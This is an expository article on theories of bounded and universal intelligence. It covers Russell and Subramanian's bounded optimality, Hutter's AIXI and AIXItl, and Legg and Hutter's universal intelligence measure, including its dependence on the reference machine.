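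Russell and Subramanian applied these methods to a simulated mail sorter that reads the postcodes on letters with 40 neural networks, which take from 1 to 40 seconds to run. A network that runs for $t$ seconds reads a fraction $1 - e^{-0.9t}$ of the codes correctly, which is 59% for the one-second network and 99% for the five-second network. If the next letter arrives before any network has finished, the machine rejects the current letter. There are about a trillion ordered sequences of these networks, but filling in the table takes on the order of a million operations.

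The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. The sorter rejects fewer letters when a fast network runs first. The sequence also kept its performance when arrival times became more irregular, while the best single network's performance dropped.

These proofs cover every program the machine can run, but only because it can run so few. For example, it can't carry partial results from one procedure to the next or choose a procedure after looking at the letter. A general-purpose computer could do both, so a bounded-optimal program for the sorter is probably not bounded-optimal for the computer that runs the simulation.

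The designer may also have to learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. If each learned procedure's quality is within 0.02 of the best for its running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the true value, another of their theorems shows that the resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best possible one. The learning takes place outside the agent, so $V$ doesn't include the computation it requires.

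### Allowing a faster machine

Exact optimality is fragile. If a new chip runs one instruction slightly faster than before, a different program may become the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program $l$ has this property if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and all environments of complexity $n > n_0$,

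$$V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n)$$

$V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster (or given $k$ times more memory). The program does at least as well as any rival if its machine is faster than the rival's by a constant factor. Giving it $k$ times longer on the old machine would not be equivalent, because the world would keep changing in the meantime.

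This makes results easier to prove. A designer no longer has to find the exact best program or account for every detail of the hardware, and can combine good components without scheduling them perfectly. For ordinary problems, where only the running time and a correct answer matter, the new property is the same as the usual notion of optimality up to a constant.

A single program can have this property for every deadline. Russell and Subramanian build one by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in sequence. With the three procedures above, it runs the quick one twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, the action it has ready at every moment is at least as good as that of the best program on the original machine. The factor is 4 because the time limits double at each stage, as in universal search.

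With the random deadline, this universal program is worth 0.55 on the faster machine, more than the best program on the original machine (0.25) and nearly as much as the best on the faster one (0.58). On the original machine, the universal program is worth only 0.16, about a third less than the best.

Russell and Subramanian would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless $k$ were enormous", but their definition puts no limit on $k$. Universal search also qualifies on problems whose solutions are quick to check, provided that some program is optimal up to a constant, and its $k$ can exceed $10^{30}$.

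### Comparing machines and finding the best program

Bounded optimality identifies the best program for one machine, but it does not rank agents on different machines. In the earlier example with a known deadline of 6 seconds, the medium procedure is bounded-optimal on the original machine, with a value of 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds and is bounded-optimal, with a value of 0.7. The medium procedure takes the same actions there and still has a value of 0.5, but it is no longer optimal. Ranking all these agents by $V$ is possible, but it favours agents on faster machines because the definition includes no penalty for faster hardware.

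The choice of environments matters just as much. If every coin in the guessing game lands heads nine times in ten, a program that always guesses 2 does as well as one that learns. If half the games use fair coins, the fixed program averages 53 cents a round and the learning program about 65. The computer scientist Sanmay Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design, but objects that it isn't obvious how to choose the set of expected problems.

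He also points out that finding the best program is intractable, so designers will typically be unable to construct a provably bounded-optimal agent. Even Russell and Subramanian's simple sequences can be hard to optimize. They cite John Binder's result that an algorithm that can only look up the probability of a deadline at one time after another needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case. They expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for richer machines. The definition guarantees that a best program exists, but a designer can try to improve on a known program without finding the best one.

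The dependence on one machine matters less in psychology, where the human brain is the machine under study. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, in *Humans*, describes a closely related approach called resource rationality, which asks how a rational agent with limited cognitive resources should act. Russell says that many researchers now reinterpret evidence of human irrationality as the mistakes one would expect from a well-designed program on limited hardware, though he adds that this takes "enough assumptions". A researcher who can choose both the brain's limits and the environments it evolved for could make almost any mistake look optimal, so the explanation is convincing only when independent evidence supports those choices.

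## 2000–2005: AIXI and its time-bounded version

Bounded optimality asks for the best program for a given machine. In April 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* instead defined an ideal agent, AIXI, assuming unlimited computing power. The paper also outlines a second agent that is limited to $t$ steps per decision and $l$ bits per program. Hutter later named it AIXItl after these limits.

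AIXI combines Solomonoff's weights with planning. It gives every possible environment program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$ and discards the programs that don't match what has happened so far. It then picks the action that leads to the highest expected reward over the rest of its life, averaged over the remaining programs by weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits this into one line:

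$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-l(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all environment programs $q$ that would output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. The bracket is the total reward from the current cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$, where a cycle is one exchange between agent and environment. The maximums and sums alternate because the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent chooses again.

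AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. Suppose it has two buttons and only two environment programs match its history so far. In both, the left button gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives 0 in the first program, which is 3 bits long, and 1 in the second, which is 5 bits long. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the first is four times as likely. With 10 presses left, always pressing left gives a total reward of 5. Trying the right button once and then pressing whichever is better gives 5.6 on average, so AIXI tries it. With 3 presses left, trying the right button would give 1.4 on average instead of 1.5, so AIXI stays with the left button.

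AIXI is the best agent on average under these weights, but not in every environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter describes two environments in which the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the action that leads to 1s in one environment leads to 0s in the other. No agent can do well in both without knowing which one it is in. AIXI can also stop exploring too soon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a proof by Laurent Orseau that in some environments, an agent like AIXI eventually settles on a strategy worth 0.5 less than the best one (on a scale from 0 to 1) and never improves.

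### Two sources of cost

Each weight in the formula is easy to calculate, but nobody can compute which environment programs belong in the sum, because no program can always distinguish slow programs from ones that run forever. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for the same reason.

Searching the possible futures would take a lot of computation even if the sums were already known. Each round of the coin game has three possible guesses and three possible results, so 40 rounds have $9^{40}$, or about $10^{38}$, possible futures. At one step per future and $10^{18}$ steps a second, going through them would take nearly 5 trillion years. A program that counts past results avoids this search because guesses don't affect the coins, but AIXI's definition includes no such shortcuts.

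Hutter ignored computing time on purpose. He calls separating data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights of his theory. His example is the RSA cipher, which anyone can break by factoring a public number into its two primes. A program that factors the number and decrypts the message is short, so AIXI needs few examples to learn to decrypt. The program would take impractically long to run, but AIXI does not take running time into account.

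### How incomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove that no program computes AIXI's policy, for any choice of universal reference machine. If a program did, we could build an environment that contains it, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program would, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight $w$. AIXI would receive no reward while following its own policy and would learn to expect less than $w$ from continuing. Deviating is worth at least $w$, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

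Some incomputable functions are easier to approximate than others. A function is *limit computable* if some program outputs a series of answers that converges to the right one, although we may never know how close the current answer is. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is limit computable because we can run the program and answer "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". The next levels of difficulty, called $\Delta^0_3$ and $\Delta^0_4$, contain problems that no ordinary program can solve even in the limit.

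Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found two reasons why AIXI may not be limit computable, one of which is that actions can tie for best. In the example above, both buttons are worth exactly 2 when 4 presses are left. An agent that can only estimate these values ever more closely can't tell whether they are equal or just very close. It can avoid the problem by accepting any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

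The other reason is that some environment programs stop producing output, and Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and then zero reward forever after. An agent that follows this definition picks the second. Leike and Hutter count all rewards, which corrects this mistake and makes the agent easier to approximate.

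| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | $\Delta^0_3$, at least as hard as the halting problem | Limit computable, at least as hard as the halting problem |
| AIXI, original definition | $\Delta^0_4$, not limit computable | $\Delta^0_3$, not limit computable |

The lower bounds for AIXI ("at least as hard" and "not limit computable") hold for particular reference machines. Leike and Hutter write in their abstracts that AIXI is not limit computable, but the bounds in the table don't settle this for the version that counts all rewards. Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but the table supports this only for versions that accept a margin of $\varepsilon$.

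Limit computability puts no bound on the number of steps a program that approximates AIXI may need before its answers are useful. Hutter says that the convergence is too slow for practical use.

### How AIXItl works

Hutter's first idea for a computable version of AIXI was to include only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. This makes the weights computable, but the agent still has to search over futures. In chess, the agent would beat any player that searches all continuations by brute force in a given time, if it had $2^l$ times as long. Hutter dismisses this as useless in practice, because a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit is very weak.

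He therefore limited the agent programs instead of the environments. AIXItl runs all the agent programs within the limits and follows the one with the best prospects. (*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes AIXItl as a limit on models of the environment, which is closer to the idea Hutter gave up.)

To make the programs comparable, Hutter requires each one to output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. The estimate is for the average reward over all environments, using AIXI's weights. A program could rank first by overestimating this average, so AIXItl accepts only programs proven never to do so.

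Such proofs are possible even though the true value is incomputable. A program can run some environment programs for a limited time and add up the weighted rewards from those that match the history. Rewards are never negative, and Hutter doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1, so the terms the program has missed could only raise the total.

AIXItl then works as follows:

1. List all strings of $l_P$ bits and check which of them are proofs that some program never overstates its expected reward. Keep those programs.
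2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, give every remaining program the history so far and let it run for up to $t$ steps. If it doesn't finish, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest claim, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

The first two steps happen only once. Programs can keep information from earlier cycles, so they don't have to start from scratch each time.

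The set-up takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, like the proof search in Hutter's fastest algorithm. For proofs of 1,000 bits, this is about $10^{307}$ steps. Each cycle then takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. For programs of 100 bits that run for 1,000 steps, this is about $10^{33}$ steps per action, roughly as many as universal search needs to find a single such program. Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about, so the set-up would take longer than all the cycles of any reasonable lifetime.

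### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that meets three conditions: it has at most $l$ bits, it takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and a proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that its estimate of its own expected reward is never too high. This means that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as the other program's after every possible history. The result follows almost directly from the construction, since AIXItl always adopts the highest estimate among these programs.

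The theorem compares the values that programs claim, not the rewards they earn. Suppose program A claims 5 in the first cycle and would earn 5 over the following cycles. In the second cycle it claims only 1, which is allowed because a program may understate its value. Program B claims 2 and would earn 2. If no other program claims more, AIXItl switches to B and earns 2, although A would have earned 5. The theorem still holds because AIXItl's claim was at least as high as A's throughout. Hutter's abstract describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits, without mentioning the distinction between claims and rewards.

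The guarantee also leaves out good programs that have no provable estimate of their future reward. If a 90-bit program plays chess brilliantly but lacks such an estimate, its claim can only be 0, and AIXItl will follow a mediocre program whose claim is 0.1. Hutter doubts that a complex program could find good actions without some kind of justification for them, but he concedes that it may be impossible to turn this justification into a claim in reasonable time. Other programs may have valid claims that can't be proved, or whose shortest proof is longer than $l_P$ bits.

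Switching between programs also causes difficulty, because each program has to continue from a situation that others created. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. The difficulty matters less when the task consists of separate episodes, since a better program can take over at the start of the next one.

AIXItl also uses far more computing than the programs it competes with, taking about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle where they take $t$. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, it needs a machine at least $2^l$ times as fast. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per decision could give each of the $2^{50}$ 50-bit strings just under 900 steps, and each 60-bit string less than one. An ordinary program that uses all $10^{18}$ steps itself could easily do better, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

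Hutter expected AIXItl to approach AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grow. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this depends on the strength of the proof system. A weak system may never prove the claims of the best programs, no matter how much time AIXItl has.

### The bounded agent came before the measure

Hutter's paper of April 2000 already gives a running time of $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle. A shorter paper from December of that year, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also gives the set-up time. In 2002 Hutter published his asymptotically fastest algorithm, which he presents alongside AIXItl as a related use of proof search. His 2005 book has a chapter on AIXItl.

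By the time he and Legg published their measure of intelligence in 2007, Hutter had been working on limited computing for seven years and had defined a ranking for limited agents, the one based on provable claims. The measure nevertheless does not account for the time or memory an agent uses, and AIXI gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter had thought about computing limits, so the omission was not an oversight.

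The ranking by claims would not have filled the gap, because it applies only to programs that make claims and orders them by what they can justify, regardless of how many steps they take. The limits $t$ and $l$ determine which programs are eligible, but a program that uses one step ranks no higher for leaving the other $t - 1$ unused.

### Computable approximations

In 2012, Hutter described AIXItl as "still computationally intractable". By then, other researchers had built cruder versions of AIXI that could run. Repeated games with two players and two actions each, such as the prisoner's dilemma, are small enough for a brute-force approximation of AIXI.

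The best known version is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the two parts of AIXI's formula that require the most computation. It replaces the set of all environment programs with context tree weighting, a data compression method that efficiently averages over a large class of models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. It also samples possible futures at random rather than going through every one, and spends more time on the promising ones, a technique that had recently succeeded in computer Go.

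The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter wrote that this silenced the criticism that his work was only a theory. The results show that a scaled-down AIXI can learn several different games. But most of AIXI's generality comes from including every computable environment, which MC-AIXI-CTW does not do. Its models predict from only the most recent bits, so they can't represent how the result of an action depends on anything earlier.

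In 2019, Susumu Katayama proposed UCAI, another computable version of AIXI, and claimed that it is stronger than AIXItl. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* objects that UCAI's computing time still grows exponentially. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the algorithms that approximate AIXI "impractical", but takes them as a sign that scores on Legg and Hutter's measure can improve steadily with more computing and data.

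Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 is about agents that are part of the world they act in. AIXI's guarantees assume that its mixture includes its environment. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, the mixture doesn't include AIXI itself, so an environment that contains a second AIXI can fall outside it. Two AIXI agents playing a game may then never learn to predict each other or settle into an equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) offers a limit-computable solution, which improves on AIXI but again has no bound on running time.

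A related problem affects models trained on whole transcripts, including the agent's own actions. AIXI's mixture predicts only how the environment responds to actions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Cole Wyeth and Hutter that a universal predictor of both actions and observations does not necessarily have the mixture's guarantees. A large language model could therefore approximate universal prediction very well and still be a poor substitute for the mixture in planning.

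## 2005–2007: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter announced their measure in a two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). They published the full version in December 2007.

### From the informal definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They based this on definitions of human intelligence that psychologists had written over the previous century. Most of those describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, which becomes the environment in Legg and Hutter's definition. Most also mention success, which implies a goal, and learning, which implies that the individual doesn't know in advance what it will face.

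The agent has to find out what its goal is. We can explain a task to a person in words, but not to a dog or a simple program, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers use food. One drawback is that an agent may earn little reward either because it can't do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

The timing of rewards also matters. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at cycle 640. Which one is better depends on how much later rewards count. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks over time, for example by 5% per cycle. At that rate, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks require planning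 further ahead than that. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't depend on the choice of factor.

They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is then simply the expected sum of all its rewards:

$$V(\pi, \mu) = \mathbf{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \ldots\right] \leq 1$$

Each environment now determines how much early rewards matter. In the coin game with coins that land heads nine times in ten, a correct guess might earn 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that guesses 1 for ten rounds and then switches to 2 has a value of 0.18, about the same as an agent that never switches, because only a thousandth of the reward is left when it switches. If each round instead offers 1% of the remaining reward, the same agent has a value of 0.75. The measure includes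 both versions of the game as separate environments.

The bound is natural for games but odd for the real world, where rewards don't come from the universe itself, let alone with a limited total. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They include this system in the environment to keep the model simple.

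A single environment would not be enough to measure intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for any deterministic agent and any one deterministic environment, some agent that ignores all observations and rewards earns the same total reward by replaying the first agent's actions. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer can simulate and that respects the bound. They exclude incomputable environments because nobody could use them to test an agent and because most have little structure to learn.

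There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each one the weight $2^{-K}$, so agents that prefer simple explanations do well on average. That preference can still fail in a particular environment. In their example, someone points to twenty \$10 notes one after another and asks "Yes or no?", and the player gets the note by answering yes. By round 13 any intelligent player would keep saying yes, but in this game a yes in round 13 gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. A rule with such an exception normally takes a longer program than the same rule without it, so the environment with the shooting gets less weight than the one without it.

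An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. If an environment has thousands of intricate rules but always returns the maximum reward, it is complex, yet every agent does perfectly in it.

The universal intelligence of a policy is the weighted sum of its values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \cdot V(\pi, \mu)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1. The formula has no term for the number of steps an agent takes.

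Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly in general, because no program computes $K$. Legg and Hutter call the formula a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one without significant regularity, even though a practical test can look for only some regularities.

### How the example agents rank

Legg and Hutter compare several agents to show that the measure gives sensible results. From lowest to highest, they are:

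1. An agent that acts at random. It comes last among agents that aren't trying to do badly, because it doesn't take advantage of any pattern.
2. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It has a high value in chess, but chess is a complex environment with little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else.
3. A table learner, which records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
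4. A table learner that takes the last two cycles into account instead of one.
5. A learner with the same memory that also plans for the next two rewards instead of one.
6. AIXI.

Two small environments show how memory and foresight help an agent. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The simple table learner can't learn this because it doesn't record its previous action, but the learner with more memory can.

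The second environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing in cycle $k$ earns nothing, but the agent then slides down in the next cycle and earns $2^{-k-1}$. Climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting for two cycles, yet an agent that considers only the next reward prefers to rest.

Legg and Hutter's argument for this order is informal. They say the learner with more memory can adapt to everything the simple one can, so it scores higher in general. But a larger table takes longer to fill, so the simple learner may earn more where one cycle of memory is enough. The rewards in the first environment also halve every cycle. After ten cycles, less than 0.001 of reward is left, so a learner that needs that long to discover the pattern gains almost nothing from it. The order is plausible, but proving it would require adding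 up such small gains and losses over all environments.

Legg and Hutter don't place humans in the ranking. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specializes in processing information from human senses. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as humans.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

An agent's $\Upsilon$ is its expected reward in a lottery that selects each environment with probability $2^{-K}$. The weights add up to less than 1, so sometimes the lottery selects no environment and the agent earns nothing. AIXI is by definition the policy that maximizes expected reward under these weights, so no agent can score higher.

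In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter write this as $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = V(\pi, \xi)$, where $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of all environments. AIXI's top score therefore isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that $\Upsilon$ measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed in his 2005 book to reflect AIXI's equations.

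AIXI's score is less than 1, because some environments return no reward whatever the agent does. No computable agent reaches AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter show that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. One way is to store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ cycles in a table, with $k$ large enough that later rewards hardly matter. The table would be astronomically large and nobody could compute its entries, but neither fact affects the score.

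### Three agents in three environments

The table illustrates the formula with an invented example, listing the values of three agents in three environments. The exhaustive agent examines every possible continuation before it acts, which takes 1,000,000 steps per decision. The learning agent keeps statistics on past results and takes 1,000 steps. The fixed-response agent always does the same thing and takes one step.

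| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Exhaustive | Learning | Fixed-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.875** | **0.70** | **0.30** |

For the learning agent, the sum is $0.9/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.4/8 = 0.70$.

The example uses three environments in place of infinitely many. Their complexities are unrealistically low, since on an ordinary reference machine even the simplest environment would need far more than one bit. Still, the omitted environments could not change the order of these agents. All the weights add up to at most 1, so the environments other than A, B and C have a combined weight of at most 0.125. Even if the learning agent earned the maximum in all of them and the exhaustive agent earned nothing, the learning agent would score 0.825 and remain behind.

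The exhaustive agent scores 25% higher than the learning agent and takes 1,000 times as many steps.

### The preference for simple environments

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but they reject the measure's heavier weighting of simple ones. They find "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious reason to think simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Machine learning researchers also prefer simple models, but they can justify this on the grounds that such models take less computation and predict new data better, without assuming that the world is simple.

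Dominitz and Manski also criticize the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to choose a single hypothesis, even by partly arbitrary criteria, when they could make predictions under every plausible one. That criticism doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter, who keep every computable environment in the sum. Their notion of simplicity isn't vague either, because $K$ has an exact value once someone has chosen a reference machine.

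The objection that we have no reason to expect a simple world is harder to answer. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that some decline in the weights is inevitable. If infinitely many environments have a finite total weight, only finitely many can weigh more than any given amount, so the weights must approach zero as programs get longer. But this doesn't explain why a 20-bit environment should weigh about 1,000 times as much as a 30-bit one. Hibbard suggests that longer programs should arguably weigh more, up to some limit, because the agent faces harder problems in them.

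He also proves that weighting all environments equally can make a measure useless. He considers all environments that have a given number of internal states and never return to an earlier one. If these have equal weights, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The past then contains no information about the future, so an agent can't benefit from learning. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments with some regularity, but Hibbard's proof doesn't show that $2^{-K}$ is the right way to do it.

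### Dependence on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They suggest using only machines with few internal states and symbols, and they expect the choice among these machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They do not prove this, and they say that nobody has found an elegant solution to the problem of choosing a reference machine.

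For any environment $\mu$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, Hibbard constructs a universal machine on which every agent's score is at least half its value in $\mu$ and less than $\varepsilon$ above that half. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs $\mu$. Programs that start with one to $n$ zeros followed by a 1 never halt. The original machine's programs still work, but only with $n+1$ zeros in front of them. For $n = 10$, all the other environments together add less than 0.001 to any agent's score.

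A much smaller change of machine moves the fixed-response agent from last to first in the worked example. Suppose environment D returns a total reward of 1 if the agent's first action is the one the fixed-response agent always takes, and 0 otherwise. The other two agents start with a different action. On the original machine, D is so complex that it has almost no weight. On a new machine, the program "1" runs D, and every old program gets a 0 in front. A, B and C each become one bit more complex, so their weights halve to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The exhaustive agent now scores 0.44, the learning agent 0.35 and the fixed-response agent 0.65.

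Leike and Hutter prove that such reversals are possible for AIXI and for every computable policy. They use discounted rewards and also allow environments that may stop, but the measure is otherwise the same. Different reference machines lead to different mixtures $\xi$ and $\xi'$, and $\max \Upsilon_{\xi'}$ denotes the highest score under $\xi'$. Their results are:

- For every AIXI policy $\pi$ based on $\xi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ such that $\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) \leq \varepsilon$ and $\max \Upsilon_{\xi'} \geq 1 - \varepsilon$.
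- For every computable policy $\pi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ such that $\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) > \max \Upsilon_{\xi'} - \varepsilon$.
- For every $\xi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ such that AIXI based on $\xi'$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score under $\xi$.

The proof of the first result gives a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$ to an environment like D, where AIXI's first action forfeits all reward and any other first action earns the maximum. To prove the second, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like the original mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives no more reward once the agent deviates. If this environment has enough weight, deviating is almost never worth the risk, so "do nothing" is nearly the most intelligent policy on some machine. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely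 subjective".

That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which show that bad machines exist but not that a programmer who picked an ordinary language would end up with one. Still, bad machines are hard to exclude. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a trusted machine can each simulate the other with a short program. But a machine from Leike and Hutter's second construction can pass this test. Simulating the original machine on the bad one takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or 20 bits when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. Simulating the bad machine on the original requires a description of $\pi$, which is short for a policy like "do nothing". The proposal also requires someone to choose the trusted machine.

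The measure is less robust to the choice of weights than it looks when only A, B and C are considered. No weights for these three could put the learning agent ahead of the exhaustive one, because the exhaustive agent earns more in all three. But Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Where two policies first choose different actions, some environment rewards one choice and punishes the other. So unless two agents have the same value in every environment, the first scores higher under some reference machines and the second under others.

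Choosing a special machine also makes it possible to calculate a few exact scores, as Alexander and Pedersen did in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (2024). They allow rewards from −1 to 1, so every environment has a mirror image with the opposite rewards. On their machine, an environment and its mirror image have the same complexity, except in one pair. If an agent ignores its rewards, as the fixed-response agent does, its scores in every other pair cancel out.

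Suppose the exceptional environment gives every agent a single reward $\alpha$ at the start and nothing afterwards. If it has a complexity of 1 bit and its mirror image has 2 bits, the agent's score is

$$\Upsilon = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \cdot \alpha = \tfrac{\alpha}{4}$$

For $\alpha = 1$ this is 0.25. Swapping the two complexities gives the same agent −0.25, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

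Alexander and Pedersen also use their method to describe a paradox. An environment gives the agent a reward of 1 and takes it back if the agent ever performs a forbidden action. One agent has a 1% chance of performing this action each turn, and another has a 99% chance. After ten turns, the first has a 90% chance of still having its reward, while the second has a chance of $10^{-20}$. But over an infinite lifetime both are certain to lose it, so both score 0 on a suitable machine. To remove the paradox, they propose scores that can differ by infinitely small amounts, though they acknowledge that discounting later rewards would also work. The paradox can't arise in this form in the original measure, where rewards are never negative and so can't be taken back.

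Measures that count computing still depend on the reference machine if they keep the weights $2^{-K}$. Dividing each agent's $\Upsilon$ by its steps per decision strongly favours the fixed-response agent, which takes a millionth as many steps as the exhaustive agent, but the exhaustive agent can still score higher on some reference machines. Suppose a machine gives all but a ten-millionth of the weight to an environment like C, in which the exhaustive agent earns 1 and the fixed-response agent earns 0. The exhaustive agent then scores about $10^{-6}$ and the fixed-response agent at most $10^{-7}$.

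## 2007: Why Legg and Hutter left computing cost out

A policy doesn't specify how many steps each decision takes, so $\Upsilon$ can't be divided by that number. Legg and Hutter leave open how an agent works out its next action, so the agent could be a computer program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. They even allow policies that no program can compute.

The two programs for the coin game would therefore tie under any formula whose only input is a policy, whatever weights or environments the formula uses. Penalizing each policy for the number of steps taken by the fastest program that computes it would not break the tie. The program that recounts a million results before each guess would be penalized for only ten steps, because the program with the counters makes the same guesses in ten.

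The number of steps an agent computes between actions can't affect the environment either, because the environment stays fixed until the agent acts, and then receives only the action. Legg and Hutter nevertheless say that taking turns is not a serious restriction.

To make the score reflect how much computing an agent does, we have to either score a program on a particular machine, as Russell and Subramanian did, or let the environment keep running while the agent computes. In the second case, the formula for $\Upsilon$ could stay the same, with "no action yet" as one of the possible actions. Either way, the score would depend on the machine as well as the program.

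### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter quote four definitions of intelligence that mention resources in their survey. David Poole and his co-authors describe an agent that makes appropriate choices with finite computation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon refer to appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". The other two definitions are Kurzweil's and that of the computer scientist Pei Wang, who describes intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider such references to resources "either superfluous, or wrong".

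Legg and Hutter think limited computing is an unavoidable part of reality. If so, every agent has limits and a definition doesn't need to mention them. They suggest that the first three definitions may be superfluous in this way. If the limits are not fundamental, someone might discover a vastly more powerful model of computation. Legg and Hutter argue that it would then be odd to say the resulting machines weren't intelligent.

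Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is much smaller.

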